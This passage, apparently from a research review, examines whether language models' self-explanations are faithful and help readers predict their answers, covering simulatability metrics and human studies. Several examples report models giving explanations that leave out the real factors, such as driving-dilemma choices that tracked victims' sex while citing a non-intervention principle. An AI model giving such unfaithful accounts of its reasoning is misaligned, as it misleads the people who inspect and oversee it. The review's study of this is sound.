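1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. In one version it reasons first and then answers (chain of thought), and in the other it answers first and then gives its reasons (post-hoc).
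2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the explanation and write new questions whose answers a reader should be able to predict from it.
3. A reader decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. The researchers discard questions for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's.

For the BLT explanation, one new question was whether it is easy to find a café in Casablanca. The explanation has no bearing on cafés, so this question was discarded. On average, about 59% of the test questions written for yes/no tasks remained after this step, or roughly six of the ten written for each explanation.

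Earlier studies showed readers a model's explanation of its answer to a question and asked them to predict that answer. Chen and colleagues point out that the explanation may reveal the answer, and that an inspector who must read an explanation for every input learns little about the model in general.

Write C* for the set of test questions that survive, h(x′) for the answer the reader infers to question x′, and M(x′) for the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

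precision = (1/|C*|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)]

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the model's answer matches the reader's expectation and 0 otherwise. If six questions remain and the model answers five as the reader expects, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

An explanation could score well on precision by covering very little. "Muslims do not eat pork" supports predictions about a narrow range of questions, while "humans do not eat meat" would support predictions about many more. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity α between pairs of surviving questions:

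generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

They calculate similarity in three ways. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words two questions share by the total number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". For example, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share "find" and "Casablanca" out of eight different words, so their similarity is 2/8, or 0.25, and the pair's generality is 0.75. This measure is crude because it treats "hard" and "difficult" as unrelated. Another compares embeddings, which should reflect that the two words mean the same.

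Generality and precision were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048. An explanation that applied to a wide range of questions was about as likely to lead to correct predictions as one that applied to only a few.

### Why readers judged what an explanation implies

When readers guess, they disagree about what an explanation covers. In one of the study's examples, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human is that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some readers thought this helped to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't help, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

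Chen and colleagues therefore had readers judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically implied an answer to the new question. Readers had to accept the model's claims even when these were false, and fill any gaps with true facts, which they could look up. In one example, the model's explanation is that the Martian volcano Olympus Mons would stick out of the Mariana Trench because it is 22 kilometres tall and the trench is 11 kilometres deep. The new question is whether the volcano would stick out of the Japan Trench, whose depth isn't in the explanation. The reader finds that this trench is about 8 kilometres deep and predicts "yes".

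The readers were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had to get at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam, and the researchers answered their questions as they worked. Even so, their agreement on yes/no questions was limited. Cohen's kappa between readers averaged 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The method measures whether the model acts as its explanation implies, and people following set instructions judge what is implied. An inspector without those instructions may come to believe something quite different. In one of the study's worked examples, a model explains that an elephant could not easily defeat a macaque because an elephant weighs about one pound. The instructions require the reader to predict that the model would also favor a tiger over an elephant. An ordinary inspector might well dismiss the weight as a mistake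 and predict the opposite.

People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support, and the test leaves these out, which would matter a great deal for SCEs. The clinician who mistakes an SCE of 110 mmHg for the threshold infers more than the SCE strictly implies. A careful reader would mark a question about a patient at 125 as unpredictable, so the researchers would discard it and the test would miss the clinician's error. Studies that ask people for their own predictions after reading counterfactual explanations are better suited to finding such mistakes.

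### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored

The researchers used two datasets. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In the Stanford Human Preference dataset, the model reads a post and two replies and picks the more helpful one. A typical explanation is that one reply gives more specific instructions, and the researchers test whether the model also picks the more specific reply to a different post.

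The table gives simulation precision as a percentage.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preference judgments | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

On StrategyQA, between one in six and one in four of the predictions that followed from an explanation were wrong. Chen and colleagues call this precision low, since guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time. In the 2024 version, they add that the models' explanations were far less precise than explanations written by people. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are best read as results from 2023.

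The researchers had expected chain of thought to be a better guide to the model's other answers than reasons given after the answer, because the model can draw on the reasoning when it produces its answer. But chain of thought was no better, and the two differed by about one percentage point on each dataset. The paper's text reports chain of thought slightly ahead on StrategyQA and slightly behind on preferences, but its table shows the reverse.

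GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on preferences. The preference scores need more caution because GPT-4 made those predictions in place of human readers. Chen and colleagues made this substitution because people agreed so little on the task (a kappa of 0.27), and because GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But when GPT-4 predicts its own choice between two replies, it may partly be picking the reply it prefers, which would raise the score even if the explanation didn't help.

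To check that the method could detect bad explanations, the researchers had the model write a post-hoc explanation for the answer it had rejected. They used only StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly, so each of these explanations supported a wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The drop is large, but the test was easy, since an explanation for a wrong answer will usually contain a false claim that the model contradicts elsewhere. The result doesn't show that the method would detect an explanation whose claims are all true but didn't influence the model's answer.

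### Plausible explanations were no more precise

The BLT explanation is coherent and relevant, and most readers would probably accept it. Chen and colleagues tested whether explanations that people rate highly also lead to better predictions. Each StrategyQA question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and method. People rated how well each explanation justified the correct answer (fully, partly or not at all), considering its clarity and factual accuracy. For each question, the researchers correlated these ratings with precision across the four explanations, then averaged the correlations over all questions.

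The correlation was practically zero, at 0.012 by Pearson's measure, which uses the scores themselves, and 0.021 by Spearman's, which uses only their rank order. Chen and colleagues argue that noisy data cannot explain this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388 and 0.376.

That comparison shows that the plausibility ratings contain some real information, but it doesn't address the noise in the precision scores. With about six test questions per explanation, an explanation whose true precision was 80% would score 67% or less about a third of the time by chance. Noise of this size would hide a weak relationship and make a moderate one look weaker, so the experiment is good evidence against a strong link between plausibility and precision, but weaker evidence that there is no link.

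The finding matters because companies train language models partly on human approval. People compare a model's replies, and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. If people approve of explanations for qualities unrelated to precision, this training could make explanations more convincing without helping people predict the model better. Chen and colleagues did not train a model to test this, so it is an inference from the correlation. They suggest rewarding a model directly for explanations that lead to correct predictions.

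### Summaries and medical advice

Many language model tasks have no short list of possible answers. A reader who knows how a model summarises news can't predict the exact wording of its next summary, but may be able to predict what it will include. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues built a version of the test on this idea in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025).

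The researchers use GPT-4 Turbo to split an explanation into separate points. An explanation of a news summary might yield four: the key event and its date, surprising details, relevant quotes, and related earlier events. GPT-4 Turbo also writes new articles as test counterfactuals. The researchers keep only articles that contain material for every point, so they would discard one without quotes. The model being tested then summarises the article, and precision is the share of the points that appear in its summary.

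For medical advice, the points in an explanation are divided into patient details, such as symptoms, and suggestions. The new patient's question must contain all the patient details, and precision is the share of the suggestions that appear in the new advice. In one example, a model's explanation of its advice on a persistently runny nose mentions a saline nasal wash, a bacterial culture, and diagnostic tests such as endoscopy. When asked about another patient with the same symptoms, the model recommends only the saline wash, so precision is 1/3.

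When students from the researchers' laboratory checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, precision was 0.81 and 0.89 for the two kinds of explanation in news summaries, but only 0.51 and 0.59 in medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues then tested three other models on a larger scale, with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the students:

| Model | News, chain of thought | News, post-hoc | Medical, chain of thought | Medical, post-hoc |
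|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Generality was also higher for news, at 0.59 to 0.67 compared with 0.19 to 0.21. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarising, than on those that depend on knowledge.

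The experiment gives only weak support for that conclusion because the two tasks differed in other ways. The instructions for news required the model to describe its approach in abstract terms without revealing the topic. This produces explanations such as "focus on the key event", which apply to almost any news summary by any model. A reader could predict that a summary will mention the key event without reading an explanation.

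The medical scores may also be too low. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96% of the news explanations into points, but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom the patient had reported, when it was a suspected cause. It also struggled to write suitable medical test questions. In the human evaluation, 52 of 90 medical questions contained every point in the explanation, compared with 74 of 76 news articles.

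A suggestion can also be missing even when the explanation wasn't misleading. Limpijankit and colleagues note that a small addition to a medical question can properly change the advice. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up first, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. The model was also told to keep its advice concise. With chain of thought, it listed several next steps before writing the advice, and any it then dropped for brevity counted against it. That may be why chain of thought scored lower than post-hoc explanation for medical advice but higher for news.

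These figures measure how many points of an explanation reappear in a text, and random guessing does not set a natural lower limit for them. They are therefore not comparable with the 77% to 84% on StrategyQA.

### What the reader already knows

Readers bring their own knowledge to the task, and Madsen and colleagues consider it hard to ensure that they predict the model's answers from its explanation instead. Chen and colleagues' rules even require readers to use outside facts where the explanation has gaps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects to one of their examples for this reason. A model explains that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale against a pea, because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The test question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. A reader who looks up the weight of a dollar bill, about one gram, will predict "yes". If the model's figure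 for the bill is three grams, it will answer "no", even though it is comparing weights as its explanation described. The explanation would then fail the test because of the model's error about the bill's weight.

Outside knowledge can also make explanations look better than they are. A reader who knows the right answer and expects the model to give it will often predict the model's answer correctly, whatever the explanation says. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who knew every right answer and expected the models to give it would have predicted 75.9% of their answers without using the explanations. Average precision on the test questions was only slightly higher, at 79.8%. The comparison is rough because the test questions were different, and the models may have been more or less accurate on them.

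The experiment with forced explanations shows that readers did not rely on outside knowledge alone. If they had, precision would have stayed about the same when the model defended a wrong answer, instead of falling by 45 points. But normal explanations mostly contain true claims, so they usually support the same answer as the reader's own knowledge. In those cases, we can't tell from a correct prediction which one the reader used.

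The obvious remedy is to have readers also make predictions without the explanation, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Limpijankit and colleagues did. They would have needed a different task, because readers who see no explanation cannot judge what it implies and have to guess what the model will do. Later studies, including Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), ask readers to guess both with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores the difference as normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the improvement in predictions with the explanation as a fraction of the most they could have improved over predictions without it.

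## Do self-explanations help or mislead someone who predicts the model?

Self-explanations usually help when the predictor is another language model. There is much less evidence on people. In the one human experiment described below, explanations made participants far more confident but barely more accurate. The explanations in these studies are all ordinary rationales, like those Chen and colleagues tested, not SCEs.

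### Measuring what an explanation adds

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a reader predicts the model's answer to each test counterfactual twice, with the original input and answer in view both times but the explanation only the second time. The two accuracies give the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an explanation raises a reader's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The reader was wrong 20% of the time without it, and it removed 6 of those 20 percentage points, so NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The same six-point rise from a starting accuracy of 0.50 would give 0.06/0.50 = 0.12. An NSG of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means accuracy didn't change, and a negative score means readers did worse with the explanation.

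NSG becomes unstable when readers already predict the model well. At a starting accuracy of 0.98, one extra correct prediction in a hundred produces an NSG of 0.50.

### Eighteen models and seven kinds of decision

The study tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In six tasks, the models predicted whether a patient had heart disease, whether a patient had diabetes, whether a breast cancer had returned, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and whether a bank customer had taken out a savings product. In the seventh, they chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

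For the first six tasks, each test counterfactual was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method on the cancer data, it produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They drew 1,000 pairs for each task, or 7,000 in total. They describe the test counterfactuals as real data, which is a slight overstatement because the employee records are synthetic and a program generated the driving dilemmas.

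Five language models then made the predictions. The table shows their average accuracy in predicting some of the 18 models, along with NSG, all as percentages.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
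| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest NSG among the 18 models. Even the lowest is positive, so every model's explanations helped on average. A small open model scored highest, and beyond the smallest sizes, larger models did not clearly do better. With GPT-5.2's explanations, predictors made about a third fewer errors but were still wrong 18% of the time.

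Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictors given the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the two figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, so both models' explanations left out much that was predictable.

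For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped predictors more than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The researchers suggest that predictors may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the longer text. With the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, explanations also helped more when the model had rated its confidence "high" rather than "medium". For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when its confidence was high and by 8.9 points when it was medium.

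The researchers measured NSG at successive stages in the training of Olmo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions. NSG generally rose during the later stages, which include training on preferences between replies. This is evidence against Chen and colleagues' worry that training on human approval merely makes explanations more convincing, but it comes from only one family of models, and the researchers do not claim that the pattern is general.

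Part of the gain may also have little to do with understanding the model. Without the explanation, all five predictors expected the answer to change too often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the model's answer had stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. The researchers rightly see this as correcting a bias, but a predictor could do that by guessing "same answer" more often, without learning what would change the model's decision. If the answer stayed the same in about 63% of the pairs, the drop in these errors would account for gpt-oss-20b's entire gain of 11 points.

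The two strongest predictors had less of this bias and gained only about 5 points. Their results correspond to an NSG of 23% to 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three. This comparison is rough because the strongest predictors made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, but it suggests that NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

### Does it matter who wrote the explanation?

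Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer knows nothing about the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from another family wrote after giving the same answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation gave her short time at the company, under three years, as the strongest reason. Claude's cited low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the test counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation and wrong when the explanations were swapped.

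The difference was much smaller over the whole experiment. The table shows NSG for the three strongest models in each family and excludes predictors from the explaining model's family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
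| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage of self-explanations over another model's explanations is larger than chance would explain in every model family, and it persists when the other model is stronger. For reasoning models, the advantage might come from the reasoning they wrote before answering, which the other model cannot see. That cannot explain Gemma 3's advantage, since it doesn't reason before it answers, though its advantage is also the smallest. In their summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to examine their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about themselves during training.

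But explanations by other families achieved between 88% and 95% of the NSG that the models' own explanations did. An outsider who knew only the input and the answer could therefore provide most of what helped the predictors. This makes a high NSG weak evidence that a model has described its own decision process, and the small advantage in the last column is better evidence. The explanations can still be useful, since models that give the same answer may often weigh the facts in similar ways.

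### When all the predictors were wrong

Explanations can help on average and still do harm in many cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls a case "highly misleading" when all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. These made up 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

The term implies that the explanation caused the errors, but the definition does not require any predictor to have been right without it, and the researchers do not report how many were. Some explanations may have turned correct predictions into wrong ones, while others may only have failed to correct predictions that were already wrong. Some predictions may also have counted as wrong because the model gave an untypical answer, since the researchers sampled only one answer to each input. The count leaves out explanations that misled only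 four of the five predictors. The range of roughly 5% to 15% is therefore not an estimate of how often explanations cause errors, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

The errors seem to have shared causes. With GPT-5.2, the five predictors were wrong 18% of the time on average. If they had erred independently, all five would have been wrong together in about 0.02% of cases, but this happened in 7.7%. A misleading explanation would produce this pattern, and so would a surprising answer from GPT-5.2.

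One of the study's examples is hard to classify for this reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as a manager earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor and discussed the pay gap between men and women, but did not mention race or marital status. When the woman was instead Black and divorced, with everything else the same, Claude predicted that she earned less than that. The explanation left out something that mattered, though we can't tell from this test whether it was race, marital status or both. But someone who hadn't read the explanation might also have expected Claude to give both women the same answer, because both were managers with the same education and hours.

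In the income dataset, changes in education or occupation made unanimous errors more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant facts, and were not systematically hiding social bias.

A driving dilemma gives stronger reason to suspect the explanation. Two male doctors, a male executive and another man were in a self-driving car. It could continue into a concrete barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who were crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that swerving would be an active manoeuvre that endangered people outside the car, and that keeping to the current path is generally better. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although all five predictors had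 expected it to continue.

Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. Its explanation had cited a "principle of not taking active measures". The study's main text attributes this phrase to GPT-5.2, but it appears in Claude's transcript. Each choice killed four men and spared four women, and neither model's explanation mentioned sex as a reason. The answers show that the stated principle was not enough to determine the choice, though one answer to each version is too little evidence that either model reliably favours women. A reader who had not seen the explanation might well have suspected that sex mattered, because nothing else differed between the versions.

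Negative NSG scores are clearer evidence of harm, because they mean that predictions were worse with the explanation than without it. On the driving dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% (95% confidence interval −44.9% to −17.4%). Average NSG over all 18 models was 6.0% on these dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations helped least on ethical and social questions, where an inspector may have the most reason to ask for one.

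### People became confident but hardly more accurate

Mayne, Kang and colleagues used only language models as predictors, although their summary asks whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour. Hong and Roth also tested people. They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no general-knowledge questions.

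The experiment used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-up questions as test counterfactuals. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They had to guess "yes" or "no" every time, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and give their reasons. Each phase produced 700 predictions.

Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or by about 14 correct predictions. Hong and Roth report no significance test, but a rough calculation is possible. If the two sets of predictions were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

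√(2 × 0.624 × 0.376 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The gain of 0.020 is smaller than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a small harm, no effect or a modest benefit.

The questions were the same in both phases, so a more sensitive test would count how many predictions switched between right and wrong. A net gain of 14 would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 predictions switched, and Hong and Roth do not report how many did. The explanation always came in the second phase, so even a significant gain might come partly from seeing the question again.

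Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale where 4 means "confident" and 5 "very confident", yet participants in the second phase were still wrong 37% of the time. Their NSG was 0.020/0.386, or about 5%. The same calculation for confidence gives 1.17/1.79, or 65% of the possible rise. A rating is not a probability, so this does not measure exactly how overconfident they were, and a second look may also have raised confidence. But the small NSG and large rise in confidence fit the warning by Madsen and colleagues about unwarranted confidence.

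Accuracy varied with the type of follow-up question. Language models had written three of the question sets in much the same way as in Chen and colleagues' study. On these sets, participants were right 53% of the time both before and after reading the explanation, little better than chance. They did best when the follow-up stayed close to the original, for example when it only replaced "all" with "some". On those follow-ups, they were right 82% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it.

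They did worst on questions that changed a condition to reverse the correct answer. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered "no". The follow-up question was whether they could if someone modified them to match bowling pins in size, shape and weight. Accuracy on this type was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it. Of the seven types, this one is closest to SCEs, since both concern what would have to be different for the answer to change. But each type had only 100 predictions per phase, so the differences in gain between types could easily be due to chance.

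The participants' written reasons help explain the mixed results. Explanations were useful when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that a national programme offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether American schools guarantee lunch. Explanations did not help when the follow-up changed a condition they had not mentioned. Another participant, asked about a dealer buying a Boeing 737-800, wrote that the explanation assumed all conditions were met and that it was unclear what GPT-4 would say if one changed.

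Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that did not determine GPT-4's answer. One reasoned that since the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive stories with no diagnostic value for the question. They do not count these harmful changes, so the net gain of 14 could include many of them, offset by a slightly larger number of helpful ones.

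Hong and Roth summarise their findings more favourably than these results support. They write in the abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", and in the conclusion they refer to measurable gains. But human accuracy fell slightly on one of the seven question types and stayed the same on another. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably and that explanations may persuade without being diagnostic.

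The claim has more support for the language models that made the same predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two, and by about 15 for GPT-4.1. But these models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66% to 81%, mainly because it declined fewer questions (8% instead of 23%). On the questions it did answer, accuracy rose only from 86% to 88%, a gain as small as the one for people.

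The language models' predictions also matched those of the participants only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. A high NSG with language models as predictors is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit as much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used newer predictors and different tasks, so people might do better there than in Hong and Roth's experiment, but it did not test this.

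### Why rationales can inform when SCEs fail

The favourable results for rationales are compatible with the experiments on small tables, in which most SCEs failed when researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change. A rationale can be useful if it shows which factors matter and in which direction, whereas an SCE that makes the smallest change has to be exactly at the point where the decision changes.

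In the invented heart disease example, an error of 2 mmHg about the model's boundary hardly affects a clinician's predictions but makes the SCE invalid. The model predicts high risk for the patient at a blood pressure of 128 or above. Suppose its rationale is that his blood pressure is high, and the clinician guesses from this that the model predicts high risk from 130 upwards. If researchers tested the clinician on otherwise identical patients with every reading from 90 to 169, the clinician would be right about 78 of the 80, missing only 128 and 129. Now suppose the model, when explaining itself, places its own boundary at 130 too. Asked for the smallest change that would lead to low risk, it answers 129, and the SCE is invalid because the model still predicts high risk at that reading.

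The tests of rationales required even less precision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* sorted ages into broad groups such as 40 to 50 and described blood pressure in words such as "normal" and "high", so a predictor never had to decide whether the model's answer would change at 127 or 128. In the saleswoman example, the predictor only needed to know that her time in the job affected GPT-5.2's answer.

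The swapped explanations support this account. Models from other families supplied most of the useful information, which suggests it was largely general knowledge that any capable model has, such as that short-serving employees are more likely to leave. As in the house-price task, this knowledge isn't enough to find a particular model's threshold. A model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is consistent with some self-knowledge, but far less than the model would need to give an exact boundary.

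The two kinds of study also measure success differently. NSG is positive whenever explanations correct more predictions than they make wrong, even if many remain wrong, whereas an SCE that narrowly misses its target still counts as invalid.

Progress in general ability is unlikely to account for the difference between the favourable study and the SCE experiments. The favourable study tested newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the SCE experiments used no models released after April 2025. But the highest NSG came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model released before most of those in the favourable study.

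This reconciliation is still an inference, because neither study gave readers both kinds of explanation for the same decisions. An invalid SCE can also still convey which factors matter. A direct test would give one group the model's rationale and another its SCE, then compare their NSG on inputs near the decision boundary and far from it. If the account above is right, SCEs should help about as much as rationales on distant inputs and do most of their harm near the boundary.

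## What do people come to believe from counterfactual explanations?

Apparently no one has published an experiment that measures how well people predict a language model's behavior after seeing its own SCEs, some of them invalid. The evidence on what SCEs lead people to believe is therefore indirect. Hong and Roth had people predict GPT-4's answers, but from ordinary rationales rather than SCEs. The human annotations that Kalyvas and colleagues used do not measure what a reader learns from an SCE.

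Some experiments have given people only true counterfactual explanations of other AI systems. Others have given people wrong explanations, but these were highlighted regions or written reasons, not counterfactuals. The experiments also differ in whether they measure how well a reader predicts the system, what the reader believes about the world, or how much the reader trusts the system, and an explanation can change one of these without changing the others.

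### True counterfactuals and predictions of the system

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the output of an invented app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five facts: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, sex, and whether the person's stomach is full. In a training phase, participants predicted the app's output for 40 people. After each prediction they saw the correct answer and a line of text. One group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read a cause, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group read only the app's output. All three groups then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

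The table gives average accuracy over both phases, with scores from two questionnaires.

| Text after each prediction | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals made about four more correct predictions out of 80 than the control group. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the difference between people who read counterfactuals and people who read causes is not (p = 0.245).

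In the experiment, counterfactuals pleased people more than they informed them only in comparison with causal explanations, which participants disliked. Satisfaction and trust were not significantly higher with counterfactuals than with the bare verdict. Warren and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are no more likely than plain descriptions to give people a falsely favourable impression.

The results for individual features matter more for SCEs. Between training and testing, participants got better at predictions that depended on sex or a full stomach, which have two possible values each. They did not improve on alcohol units, weight or drinking time, whichever text they read. Yet each counterfactual lay close to the decision boundary, because the researchers had changed one feature in small steps until the verdict changed. If people struggle to learn a numerical threshold from dozens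 of true, nearly minimal counterfactuals, a clinician is unlikely to learn a model's blood pressure threshold from one SCE that may be false. The clinician's task is easier in one respect, because the SCE concerns the same patient, whereas Warren and colleagues tested people on new individuals.

In other experiments with true explanations, confidence and accuracy did not reliably rise together. Warren and colleagues describe a study of an insulin-dosing app in which people who read contrastive rules thought they understood the app better, but predicted its behavior no better than a control group and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes a study by Wang and Yin with the opposite result: counterfactuals improved people's predictions on test cases but did not reliably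 make them more confident. An inspector's confidence after reading an SCE is therefore a poor guide to how much they have learned.

### Seeing the system's real answers

*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that answers questions about pictures. Participants saw a picture, a question such as "What sport is being played?", and the system's answer. Some also saw two copies of the picture, each with a different part erased, and the system's answers for those copies. All participants then predicted whether the answer would change if another part were erased. Accuracy was 67.0% for those who had seen the altered copies and 61.3% for those who had not, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

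These counterfactuals record what the system did, so they correspond to SCEs that have already passed the three-step test. The gain of about six points therefore roughly indicates how much a reader might learn from checked SCEs.

In a second, harder task, participants predicted whether the system would answer the same question correctly for a new picture. The table gives their accuracy separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong, and averages the two so that someone who always predicts success scores only 50%.

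| Examples seen beforehand | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Two random pictures and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Parts erased, guided by where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Parts erased, guided by the system's own attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Two real pictures with a different correct answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

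Alipour and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals help more than random examples. The two better versions helped by only 1.5 to 2.6 points more, and people who saw the version guided by the system's attention did worse than those who saw random examples. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeing any two extra answers.

Participants who saw the real pictures scored highest on average, but only because they became better at predicting the system's successes. They were slightly worse at predicting its failures than people who had seen no examples. Seeing the system give sensible answers to related pictures may have made them more optimistic about it in general. The comparison is imperfect, since the system was right in 64% of that group's test cases and in only 52% to 53% of the other groups'. Still, it suggests that an inspector who sees only counterfactuals that worked could expect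 too much of a model.

### Learning which features matter

A single counterfactual does not show which features the system ignores. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) tested a type of explanation meant to show this. An alterfactual explanation changes the irrelevant features as much as possible and shows that the decision stays the same.

The researchers invented an AI that detects forged historical documents. It classifies a document as forged if it has 50 words or fewer, or if it has 51 to 150 words and is on light or medium parchment. The year of creation has no effect. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, the counterfactual raised the word count to 51. The alterfactual kept the 40 words but changed the parchment to light and the date to 200 AD, because neither matters for a text that short.

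Mertes and colleagues showed 113 participants counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Participants predicted the AI's verdict on eight documents, then rated how relevant each feature was. Those who saw only alterfactuals rated relevance more accurately than every other group, including those who saw only counterfactuals (Cohen's d = 0.89, a large difference). Those who saw both types did not benefit, which the researchers attribute to information overload.

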